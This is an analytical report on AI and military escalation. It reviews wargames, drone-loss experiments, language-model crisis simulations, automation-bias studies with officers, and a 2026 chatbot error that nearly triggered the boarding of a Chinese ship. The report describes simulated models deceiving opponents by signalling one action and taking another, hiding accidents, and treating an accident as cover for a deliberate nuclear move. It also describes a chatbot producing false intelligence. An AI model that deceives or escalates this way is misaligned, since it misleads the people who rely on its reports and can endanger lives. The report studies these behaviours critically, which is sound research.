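The fighting escalated until it killed people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Leaders might therefore pay little attention as an exchange between machines grows, then respond much more strongly once people die.

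Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. A player who lets the machines act alone looks committed because they have given up some of their power to stop them, which both sides may need later. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. An article about the same game from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that machines will have to deter other machines as well as people.

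This was one game, and the systems in it were imaginary. The designers and players decided how the systems behaved. The result shows that specialists could escalate in this way without intending to, but not how likely this is.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied a single reply to an attack under much tighter control. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing a US military planning cell. In the scenario, the invented state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three were told it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

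All three teams whose crewed aircraft was shot down proposed a military strike in retaliation, while none of the four drone teams did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft Katunia shot down, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, although seven teams are too few to measure its size.

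A survey of 158 US officers gave a similar result. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

The drone teams joked about their loss, and one participant suggested sending Katunia a bill. That participant's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In one of the other games, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But both groups mostly discussed how to prevent the next attack and protect America's reputation. Even the teams that proposed strikes tried to limit them. One chose a single missile site, and another chose hangars to reduce the risk of casualties.

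Two real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In the turn-by-turn example's terms, using a drone lowers the opponent's gain from one round to the next, because the drone's owner has a lower response ratio after losing it. But this restraint may not last into a second round. One drone team planned to send fighter jets to escort the next drone, which would have put pilots within range of Katunia's missiles. The team also threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again.

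States may also shoot at drones more readily because they expect a mild response, as Lin-Greenberg found in a separate game. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate (*The Remote Revolution*, 2025). The overall risk of war then depends on which effect is larger, and the seven games could not show which is. Katunia followed a script, so no team saw how it would have responded to their moves.

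### The first simulations with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of a language model in charge of eight invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. After each day, another model summarised the consequences, and the summary became part of every nation's input for the next day.

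The researchers tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five showed some form of escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. The nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Software ran the entire action-counteraction loop, but all eight nations in a simulation used the same model, so the experiment could not show how different systems would respond to each other.

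In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, who also worked on that study, and other colleagues compared language models with human experts. The players responded to a crisis between the United States and China in two moves. In the first, they chose a response and set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had not worked as intended and planned what to do next. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

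Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested a later group, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulations, and scored each strike by the civilian casualties it might cause. The models chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Llama 3.1 chose far more strikes on civilian targets than Gemini 2.5, averaging 3.47 per simulation compared with 0.90.

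### A tournament of nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

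On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then wrote a public signal of what it intended and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action the other had taken. Opponents therefore could not use a signal to anticipate the move it accompanied, but comparing past signals with actions showed how honest each side had been.

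The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each a value for the analysis, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight conciliatory options, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, a test explosion and threats against forces |
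| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from a single tactical one to several |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities and a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. A lead of five points won the game outright.

### How far the models escalated

At least one side used nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95 percent of them. Payne also reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, were used in 95 percent of games. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne called nuclear use "near-universal". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* is more measured, noting that sides crossed the tactical threshold less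 often than they threatened to.

The two descriptions differ because one counts by game and the other by model. At least one side crossed the threshold in nearly every game, but Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

All these figures count every action with a value of 450 or more as nuclear use, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. A game in which one side threatened to destroy cities would count even if nobody fired a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before either had used a nuclear weapon, so the true rate of use may be somewhat lower.

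In about 650 choices, no model took any of the eight conciliatory options. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". The rules partly explain it, because a side that made a concession while its opponent pressed on would lose territory. Even so, it is surprising that no losing side took the option to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire.

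*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which decisive victories were rare and most conflicts ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, every game had a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout. The rules of Payne's game tend to produce knockouts because they award territory for out-escalating the opponent and end the game at five points.

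Whether an exchange grew depended heavily on which models were playing. Three games used the same scenario, in which allies were watching for signs of weakness:

| Players | Highest value reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |

Each row has only one game, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the pattern is what different response ratios would produce. Two restrained players kept the crisis low for 40 turns, and the peak was lower with one restrained player than with none.

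GPT-5.2's restraint led it to lose all four games it played against other models without a deadline. In the turn-by-turn example, one side could calm an exchange because each side was only responding to the other. Payne's models were also competing for territory, so a mild reply gave the opponent an opportunity, as the deterrence model would predict.

The forecasts allow a rough check on whether misreading opponents drove the escalation. Gemini overestimated its opponents' next moves by an average of 55 points, which Payne thinks may explain some of its aggression. GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43. Claude's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, and its forecasts were the most accurate of the three. It still crossed the tactical threshold most often, so correcting its misreadings would not have been enough to curb its escalation.

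### When one side's move was an accident

One rule in the tournament nearly isolates the feedback loop. When a model chose an action with a value of 125 or more, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The program told the model that its move had been an accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe action.

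This resembles the start of the incident between Arda and Belen, where one side's action looked more threatening than it was. The advantage of the simulation is that it distorted randomly selected moves, and Payne has a record of what the player intended.

There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. *AI Arms and Influence* counts 268 nuclear-level moves that were followed by another turn, so roughly one such move in six or seven was an accident. That rate is near the top of the range of probabilities, which suggests that the models usually rated the risk of miscalculation as high and made the move anyway.

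The prompts encouraged each model to consider explaining an accident in its next public statement, but no model ever did. Some reasoned that staying silent gave them an advantage. GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident had opened a "'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. Claude reasoned that one of its accidents might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment.

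The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. This example combines the first and fourth steps of the claim, since a player misread a move and then used it as evidence of the opponent's character.

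It may be too harsh to call it an error when opponents assumed that Claude exceeded its signals deliberately. In the middle of the scale, between 200 and 500, 70 percent of Claude's actions were more severe than it had signalled. Accidents can explain only a minority of those, so the assumption would usually have been right. It was much less safe with GPT-5.2, which went well beyond its signals in only about 10 percent of its moves, and accidents may have caused a large share of those.

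The models also had poor information. Each turn, the program showed them a panel comparing the opponent's recent signals with its actions. If a nuclear action went far beyond the signal, the panel labelled it a "major escalation". The program then stored the event in the model's memory as a betrayal, which could influence its assessments for ten turns or more. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* notes that the models recalled an opponent's shocking actions especially well.

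The panel had no label for an accident. A model could treat an event as a possible accident, but only the opponent could confirm it, and the opponent did not. This resembles operator lock-in, with a language model in the operator's place. Like the word "confirmed" on the Ardan screen, the panel's label presents an interpretation as if it were part of the record.

Payne quotes the models but does not report how much stronger the accidents made their replies. A researcher could estimate this by taking moves that began at the same level and carried the same risk rating, then comparing replies to the moves that the program made more severe with replies to the moves it left alone. The difference would show how much of a false signal passes into the next move, which is close to a response ratio. Others can try this because the code and results are public, though forty-six accidents, divided among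 three models and several levels, would give only a rough answer.

### Did GPT-5.2 choose all-out nuclear war?

In three games, a side reached 1000, the level of all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose that action once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. The main text of *AI Arms and Influence* attributes both cases to the accident rule, but several footnotes state that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war.

The main text is almost certainly right. In the first case, it gives GPT-5.2's choice as 725, which stands for several tactical strikes. The model's explanation, written before the program changed the move, describes attacks "strictly limited to military targets", which fits 725 but not an attack on a capital city. In the second case, the text gives the choice as 950, the final warning. Payne quotes no explanation from that turn, so there is less to check. Both jumps fit the rule, since going from 725 to 1000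 takes three steps and going from 950 to 1000 takes one. The footnotes probably repeat the action that the program recorded after the accident. If so, they describe an accident as a choice, which is the mistake the rule was meant to provoke in opponents.

This also changes the interpretation of the first case. Payne presents it as a trap, in which GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. GPT-5.2 did mislead its opponent on the second-to-last turn, when it signalled 350 and chose 80, but on the final turn it signalled 725 and chose 725. The accident created the gap between that final signal and the resulting action.

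The correction is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.2 had already climbed to a level where a single accident could produce all-out war. An accident of at most three steps can reach 1000 only from 725 or higher.

### What threats achieved

Payne also examined how opponents responded on the next turn. They de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear-level moves of any kind, including mere signals, and 18 percent of the time after moves of 450 or more. Axios applies the 25 percent figure to the use of nuclear weapons, which makes such use look more effective than it was. A table in the appendix to *AI Arms and Influence* gives a still lower rate of 14 percent (4 of 28 cases), without explaining the difference.

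The models also made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 77 of them (27 percent) and stayed at the same level or escalated after the rest.

Payne concludes in the abstract that threats "more often provoke counter-escalation than compliance". The 73 percent figure does not establish this, because it includes both opponents who hit back harder and those who carried on as before. Only the first group escalated the exchange, so readers would need separate figures for each group to check the claim.

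It is also unclear whether the threats had any effect. Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, which might also have been about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the result mostly describes how opponents responded to a model that often failed to carry out its threats.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won six out of eight with one. Claude's median was about 850 in both groups, though it had less room to rise.

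Payne suspects that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but had not ruled it out, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame the reluctance. On the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won.

That reasoning was correct within the game, which stopped before the opponent could retaliate. A real government that used a nuclear weapon to meet a deadline would still have to deal with the aftermath. The result may apply better to leaders who believe they are about to lose power or their lives, because they too may not expect to face the consequences.

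The deadlines limited the number of turns but not how long a model could reason on each one. These games therefore do not test the third step of the claim, that speed removes the chance for correction.

The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from that of the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines included one where the enemy planned to overthrow the government and another where it was about to launch a nuclear attack. The briefing for the nuclear attack game stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Readers of the published code have also objected that the prompt for the deadline games described nuclear options as potentially important.

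Payne acknowledges the problem but argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the stories to explain the change. This argument has some support, since GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario, before the program enforced the deadline, even though the briefing urged it to strike first. But the two medians are based on only six and eight results, and two of the six come from the game GPT-5.2 played against itself.

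### Models that doubted the warning

The nuclear-attack scenario resembles the fear behind RYAN. Its briefing gave both sides the same false warning, that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the other was preparing to strike, but not all the models accepted it.

In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a final nuclear warning three times in a row while gradually increasing its use of nuclear weapons. Its opponent, Gemini, treated the signals as cover for a larger strike and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Gemini treated GPT-5.2's behaviour as confirmation of the briefing, much as Soviet leaders took the American reaction to the downing of the Korean airliner as confirmation of a campaign against them.

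Claude looked for weaknesses in the same briefing. It noticed that another part of its instructions rated confidence in the intelligence as only moderate, and it warned that acting on flawed information could trigger the exchange it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and Gemini, again the opponent, then de-escalated too. Like Petrov, Claude had a reason to doubt the warning, but it found that reason in its own instructions, so a consistent briefing might have convinced it.

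Claude later ended the calm by escalating step by step, and it won. In a different scenario, playing against itself, Claude described the situation as "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and immediately ordered several nuclear strikes. It explained that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. A system that can recognise an escalatory spiral may still escalate if it predicts that restraint would leave it worse off.

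### No adviser and no veto

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Every scenario began as a crisis, so the tournament could not measure how often such models would turn a quiet situation into one. The companies have since replaced all three models, and Payne's results show that models can differ greatly from one another, so the newer ones may behave differently.

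The largest gap for this report's question is that no people took part. If GPT-5.2 had only advised an officer, that officer might have phoned the other side to explain that a strike was an accident. An officer on the receiving end might have asked whether it was one, but would also have seen the panel with the words "major escalation" and might have trusted it.

Payne's simulation could be adapted to test why officers approve strong replies to accidental escalation. Officers on both sides would receive a model's assessment and recommendations, and the program would occasionally make one side's move more severe than its officers had chosen. Some officers would also have a separate source of information about the opponent. If both groups approved equally strong replies to these accidents, the fault would lie in how people use the evidence. If the officers with a second source replied more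 mildly, the fault would lie in the information the system had not shown the others.

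## How officers respond to advice from a machine

Payne's tournament of nuclear crises did not show how an officer would respond to a machine's recommendation. Several research teams have studied this by giving cadets, officers and civilians advice from a machine and recording how they used it. In most of these experiments, participants could check the advice against what they saw themselves, which an operator in a crisis may be unable to do.

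### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

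Reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer 20 percent of the time after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more are better at judging when to use it.

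The curve alone does not prove this, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants who had done poorly during practice provide better evidence. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the answer changes that affected accuracy were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most background.

The average participant got 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between "friendly" and "enemy". Many people therefore had no firm judgement for the advice to override.

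### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had 10 seconds per image in the easier rounds. In the harder rounds they had 7 seconds, and one of the three features needed to identify the aircraft was completely hidden.

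The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for the public. Neither group responded very differently to algorithms than to human analysts. But the cadets changed their answers more often when the source had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 percent) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The public's rates were almost identical in the two cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

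Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Outside the experiment, a well-tested system should deserve more trust. But in the experiment both kinds of source were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding only to a description. They might respond the same way to a supplier that exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested a product.

The article's descriptive tables show higher rates of changing answers, 0.14 for the cadets and 0.23 for the public, across all rounds with advice, easy or hard. The lower rates probably come from a narrower set of rounds, which the article does not identify. Leaving out the harder rounds would explain little of the difference between the two sets of rates, since difficulty raised the rate by only three or four percentage points in the nine-country survey. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers about 60 percent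 as often as the public.

### How often the advice misled them

Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds where the advice came from an algorithm. Participants in those rounds could see every feature they needed to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
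| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful measure of automation bias because it covers only the rounds where the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and trust in and knowledge of AI. The real gap between officers and the public may be wider, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone whose first answer was already wrong, and the public probably started out wrong more often.

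The 44 percent figure is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the advice was right in only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. If cadets had really rejected correct advice 229 times, they would have turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. This must have happened often, since the cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right.

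Military education may explain why the advice misled cadets less often, but the experiment cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, when people had less experience with AI tools. The cadets were also better at the task, although the advice still misled them less often after adjusting for practice scores.

The experiment also could not test whether people miss something because a machine fails to mention it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which medical students made this mistake, overlooking prescribing errors that their software had not flagged. A military operator could also overlook a civilian vehicle because the display did not mark it.

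### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people showed more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Mistakes remind users to check an aid, so users of a very accurate aid get few reminders, as was the case for most Patriot crews in 2003.

An accurate aid also makes its user's objections less likely to be right. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 recommendations and has independent judgement that is right 90 percent of the time.

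| | Aid is right 80% of the time | Aid is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations the officer disputes | 180 | 9 |
| Right recommendations the officer disputes | 80 | 99 |
| Share of disputes in which the officer is right | 69% | 8% |

With the better aid, the officer is wrong in 92 percent of disputes. An officer who overruled it in every dispute would make 100 errors, while one who always deferred would make ten. Deferring is therefore better if all errors are equally serious, but in a crisis one of those ten might start a war. The officer could instead investigate every dispute, but there may not be time for 108 investigations to find the aid's nine errors.

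The 99 percent figure is also an average over past cases. The rate may be much lower in a crisis unlike any the developers used to train or test the system.

People can make many errors when bad advice follows a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. All the radiologists began with the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to their later errors.

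Wrong advice misled the radiologists far more often than it misled the cadets, perhaps partly because a mammogram is harder to interpret than the shape of a wing. An opponent's intentions are also hard to interpret, so the cadets' results may understate how often wrong advice would mislead officers in a crisis.

Researchers disagree about how much training helps. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people who had encountered system errors during training checked the system more often afterwards. But the prescribing study reports that interventions to encourage checking have had little success.

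### Serving officers and realistic tasks

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. In October 2023, each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated how much they trusted the technology. Nine features varied randomly across the scenarios, including precision, human control and the number of civilians killed.

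On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when people shared control with the system and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 between the lowest and highest levels. Trust did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

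Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenarios describe technology used by army forces in battle. The officers also knew how precise each system was and how many civilians had died. In a real crisis they might have to get that information from the system itself.

An officer who has little trust in a system may still use it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls it a serious problem that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them.

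*Black Box Warfare* (2026) studied a more realistic decision. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

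According to Shereshevsky, the gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports only that explanations reduced the aversion, and describes participants' evaluations as more thoughtful. But preferring a human source is not a mistake if that source is more accurate, and an explanation that increases trust does harm if the recommendation is wrong. Without a record of which recommendations were right, comparing the sources cannot show whether the preference was mistaken or the explanations were harmful.

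An Australian experiment in 2024 also varied the accuracy of the advice. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot at a stranger. Some clips had labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

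The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The object in the stranger's hands mattered much more. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the sharper footage showed a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it showed a camera, because they usually shot the person holding it.

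Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own observations, perhaps because the instructions warned them that labels could be wrong. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result is still a reminder that people can ignore a machine's advice and judge poorly.

None of these military experiments found officers or cadets approving whatever a machine recommended, which is evidence against the view that military personnel inevitably do so. However, as Wood and colleagues argue, conclusions about one type of military AI may not hold for another. The participants also worked on short tasks, without the exhaustion of war or a commander demanding more approvals per hour.

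### Reliance without lock-in

The West Point result seems to suggest that people could stop an action-counteraction loop. Cadets avoided following wrong advice in more than 90 percent of the easier rounds. In the turn-by-turn example, the exchange between Arda and Belen died out if operators on both sides removed about 26 percent of their software's overestimate.

But the cadets could see the aircraft, while Belen's commander knew about the Ardan radars only through software and could not observe Arda's intentions to check whether the software was right. The cadets started afresh with each image, so a mistake in one round did not affect the next. In a crisis, a false assumption can persist and influence how staff interpret everything that follows. A cadet's answer also could not change whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, but a real opponent may become more hostile because of how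 a commander responds.

The experiments therefore measure reliance on advice, not lock-in. The harder West Point rounds come closest to lock-in, because the hidden feature sometimes kept participants from checking the advice. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their error counts for that reason. Their data could still show whether cadets deferred more when they could not check. But the harder rounds also allowed less time, so a new experiment would have to vary time and information separately.

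### An experiment that would measure lock-in

Such an experiment could put each officer in charge of one side of a border, facing an opponent programmed to seek peace and answer every move with a slightly weaker one. The officer's decision-support system would begin with several correct assessments to gain some of the officer's trust. It would then label one of the opponent's routine precautions as preparation for an attack and keep that interpretation for the next ten turns.

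As in the proposed adaptation of Payne's simulation, only some officers would have a second source of information. Here half of them, chosen at random, could open reports from an observer who had seen the opponent's forces directly. Both groups would have the same time and options. On each turn, officers would estimate the chance that the opponent was planning an attack, before and after seeing its latest move. The program would record these estimates, the strength of each reply, the reports each officer opened and any requests for further information.

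If officers with the observer's reports corrected the false assumption, while those without them asked for other evidence but still expected an attack, the difference between the groups would measure lock-in. If officers with the reports ignored or dismissed them, the problem would be automation bias. If both groups corrected the assumption equally well, the opponent's restraint would have been enough to expose the error, and fears of lock-in would look exaggerated, at least for this kind of crisis.

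A third group would play with a correct first assessment, to show how strongly officers respond when they haven't been misled. Officers who hadn't played could then watch recordings of the misled group's games, and they too would be given the correct assessment. If they saw the opponent's reactions as defensive where the players had seen proof of an attack, the false label would have changed how the players interpreted those reactions. This comparison would test the fourth step of the claim, in which operators confirm the error.

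About 90 officers in each of the two main groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference such as 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other still expecting an attack at the end. The West Point study had enough participants for that comparison. Later versions could measure how much the time limit and the fixed list of options each add, by giving some officers thirty minutes instead of two and letting some write their own options.

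## AI in targeting and intelligence: Gaza and the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and help choose targets. That spring, a wrong answer from a chatbot contributed to the launch of American military aircraft. Reporters have pieced together two serious errors from the war. In one, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report about its cargo. In the other, an American missile hit a school.

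### A false report about a ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN article that broke the story on 18 September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The claim came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's commando forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst took intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding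 into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

Four sources told CNN that the military began planning to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

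One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is a guess about how China would have reacted, so it deserves less weight than the first.

### What nobody has established

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The type of chatbot may not matter much, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

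Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, also notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials eventually discovered the error. How they discovered it matters most for judging the risk. If the military found the error by routinely re-examining intelligence before any boarding, the same procedure would probably catch the next false report. But that report might get through if this error was found only because one officer happened to be suspicious, as Petrov was in 1983.

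The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error. CNN credits "officials" who examined a report "put together by a special operations command analyst", so the newspaper probably misread CNN's account.

The other news accounts all retell CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Four sources are a reasonable basis for a story about a secret operation, but the public has not seen the report or the chatbot's answer.

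### How a standard format can hide a guess

Intelligence reports follow a standard format so that commanders can find the main points quickly. The format used to be weak evidence that someone had checked the claims, because only trained analysts could write such reports, and they usually compared the sources first. A chatbot can put any claim into the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked it.

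The report on the ship drew on the manifest, intercepted signals and the chatbot's own inference. An officer could check the manifest against other shipping records and ask the agency that intercepted the signals what they contained, but the inference had no source to check. If the report stated everything in the same official prose, readers could not tell that the nuclear claim rested on the inference. The mention of secret intercepts may have made the claim more convincing, even if the intercepts contained nothing about weapons.

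People can hide the origin of a claim without software. Under constant pressure to report from an anxious headquarters, the KGB's London station sent Moscow its report on blood donors without mentioning that its own officers doubted the threat. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and much harder to see the data behind it. In 2026, one analyst using a chatbot was enough to obscure a claim's origin.

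Once a report circulates, a second analyst might ask another chatbot about the same ship. If that chatbot searches recent intelligence reports, it could return the nuclear claim and cite the first report as an official source. If the second analyst then repeats the claim, a commander might count the two reports as independent confirmation. Nobody has reported that this happened with the Chinese ship, but it could happen wherever analysts' tools search reports that other analysts' tools helped write.

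Such errors may become more common simply because more people are using the tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up military use of AI. According to the Jerusalem Post, a memo announcing it promised to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. If one in a thousand of them asked one important question a week, and 1 percent of the answers contained a serious mistake, there would be 30 serious mistakes a week. These rates are invented, but even a very accurate tool would produce some errors with this many users.

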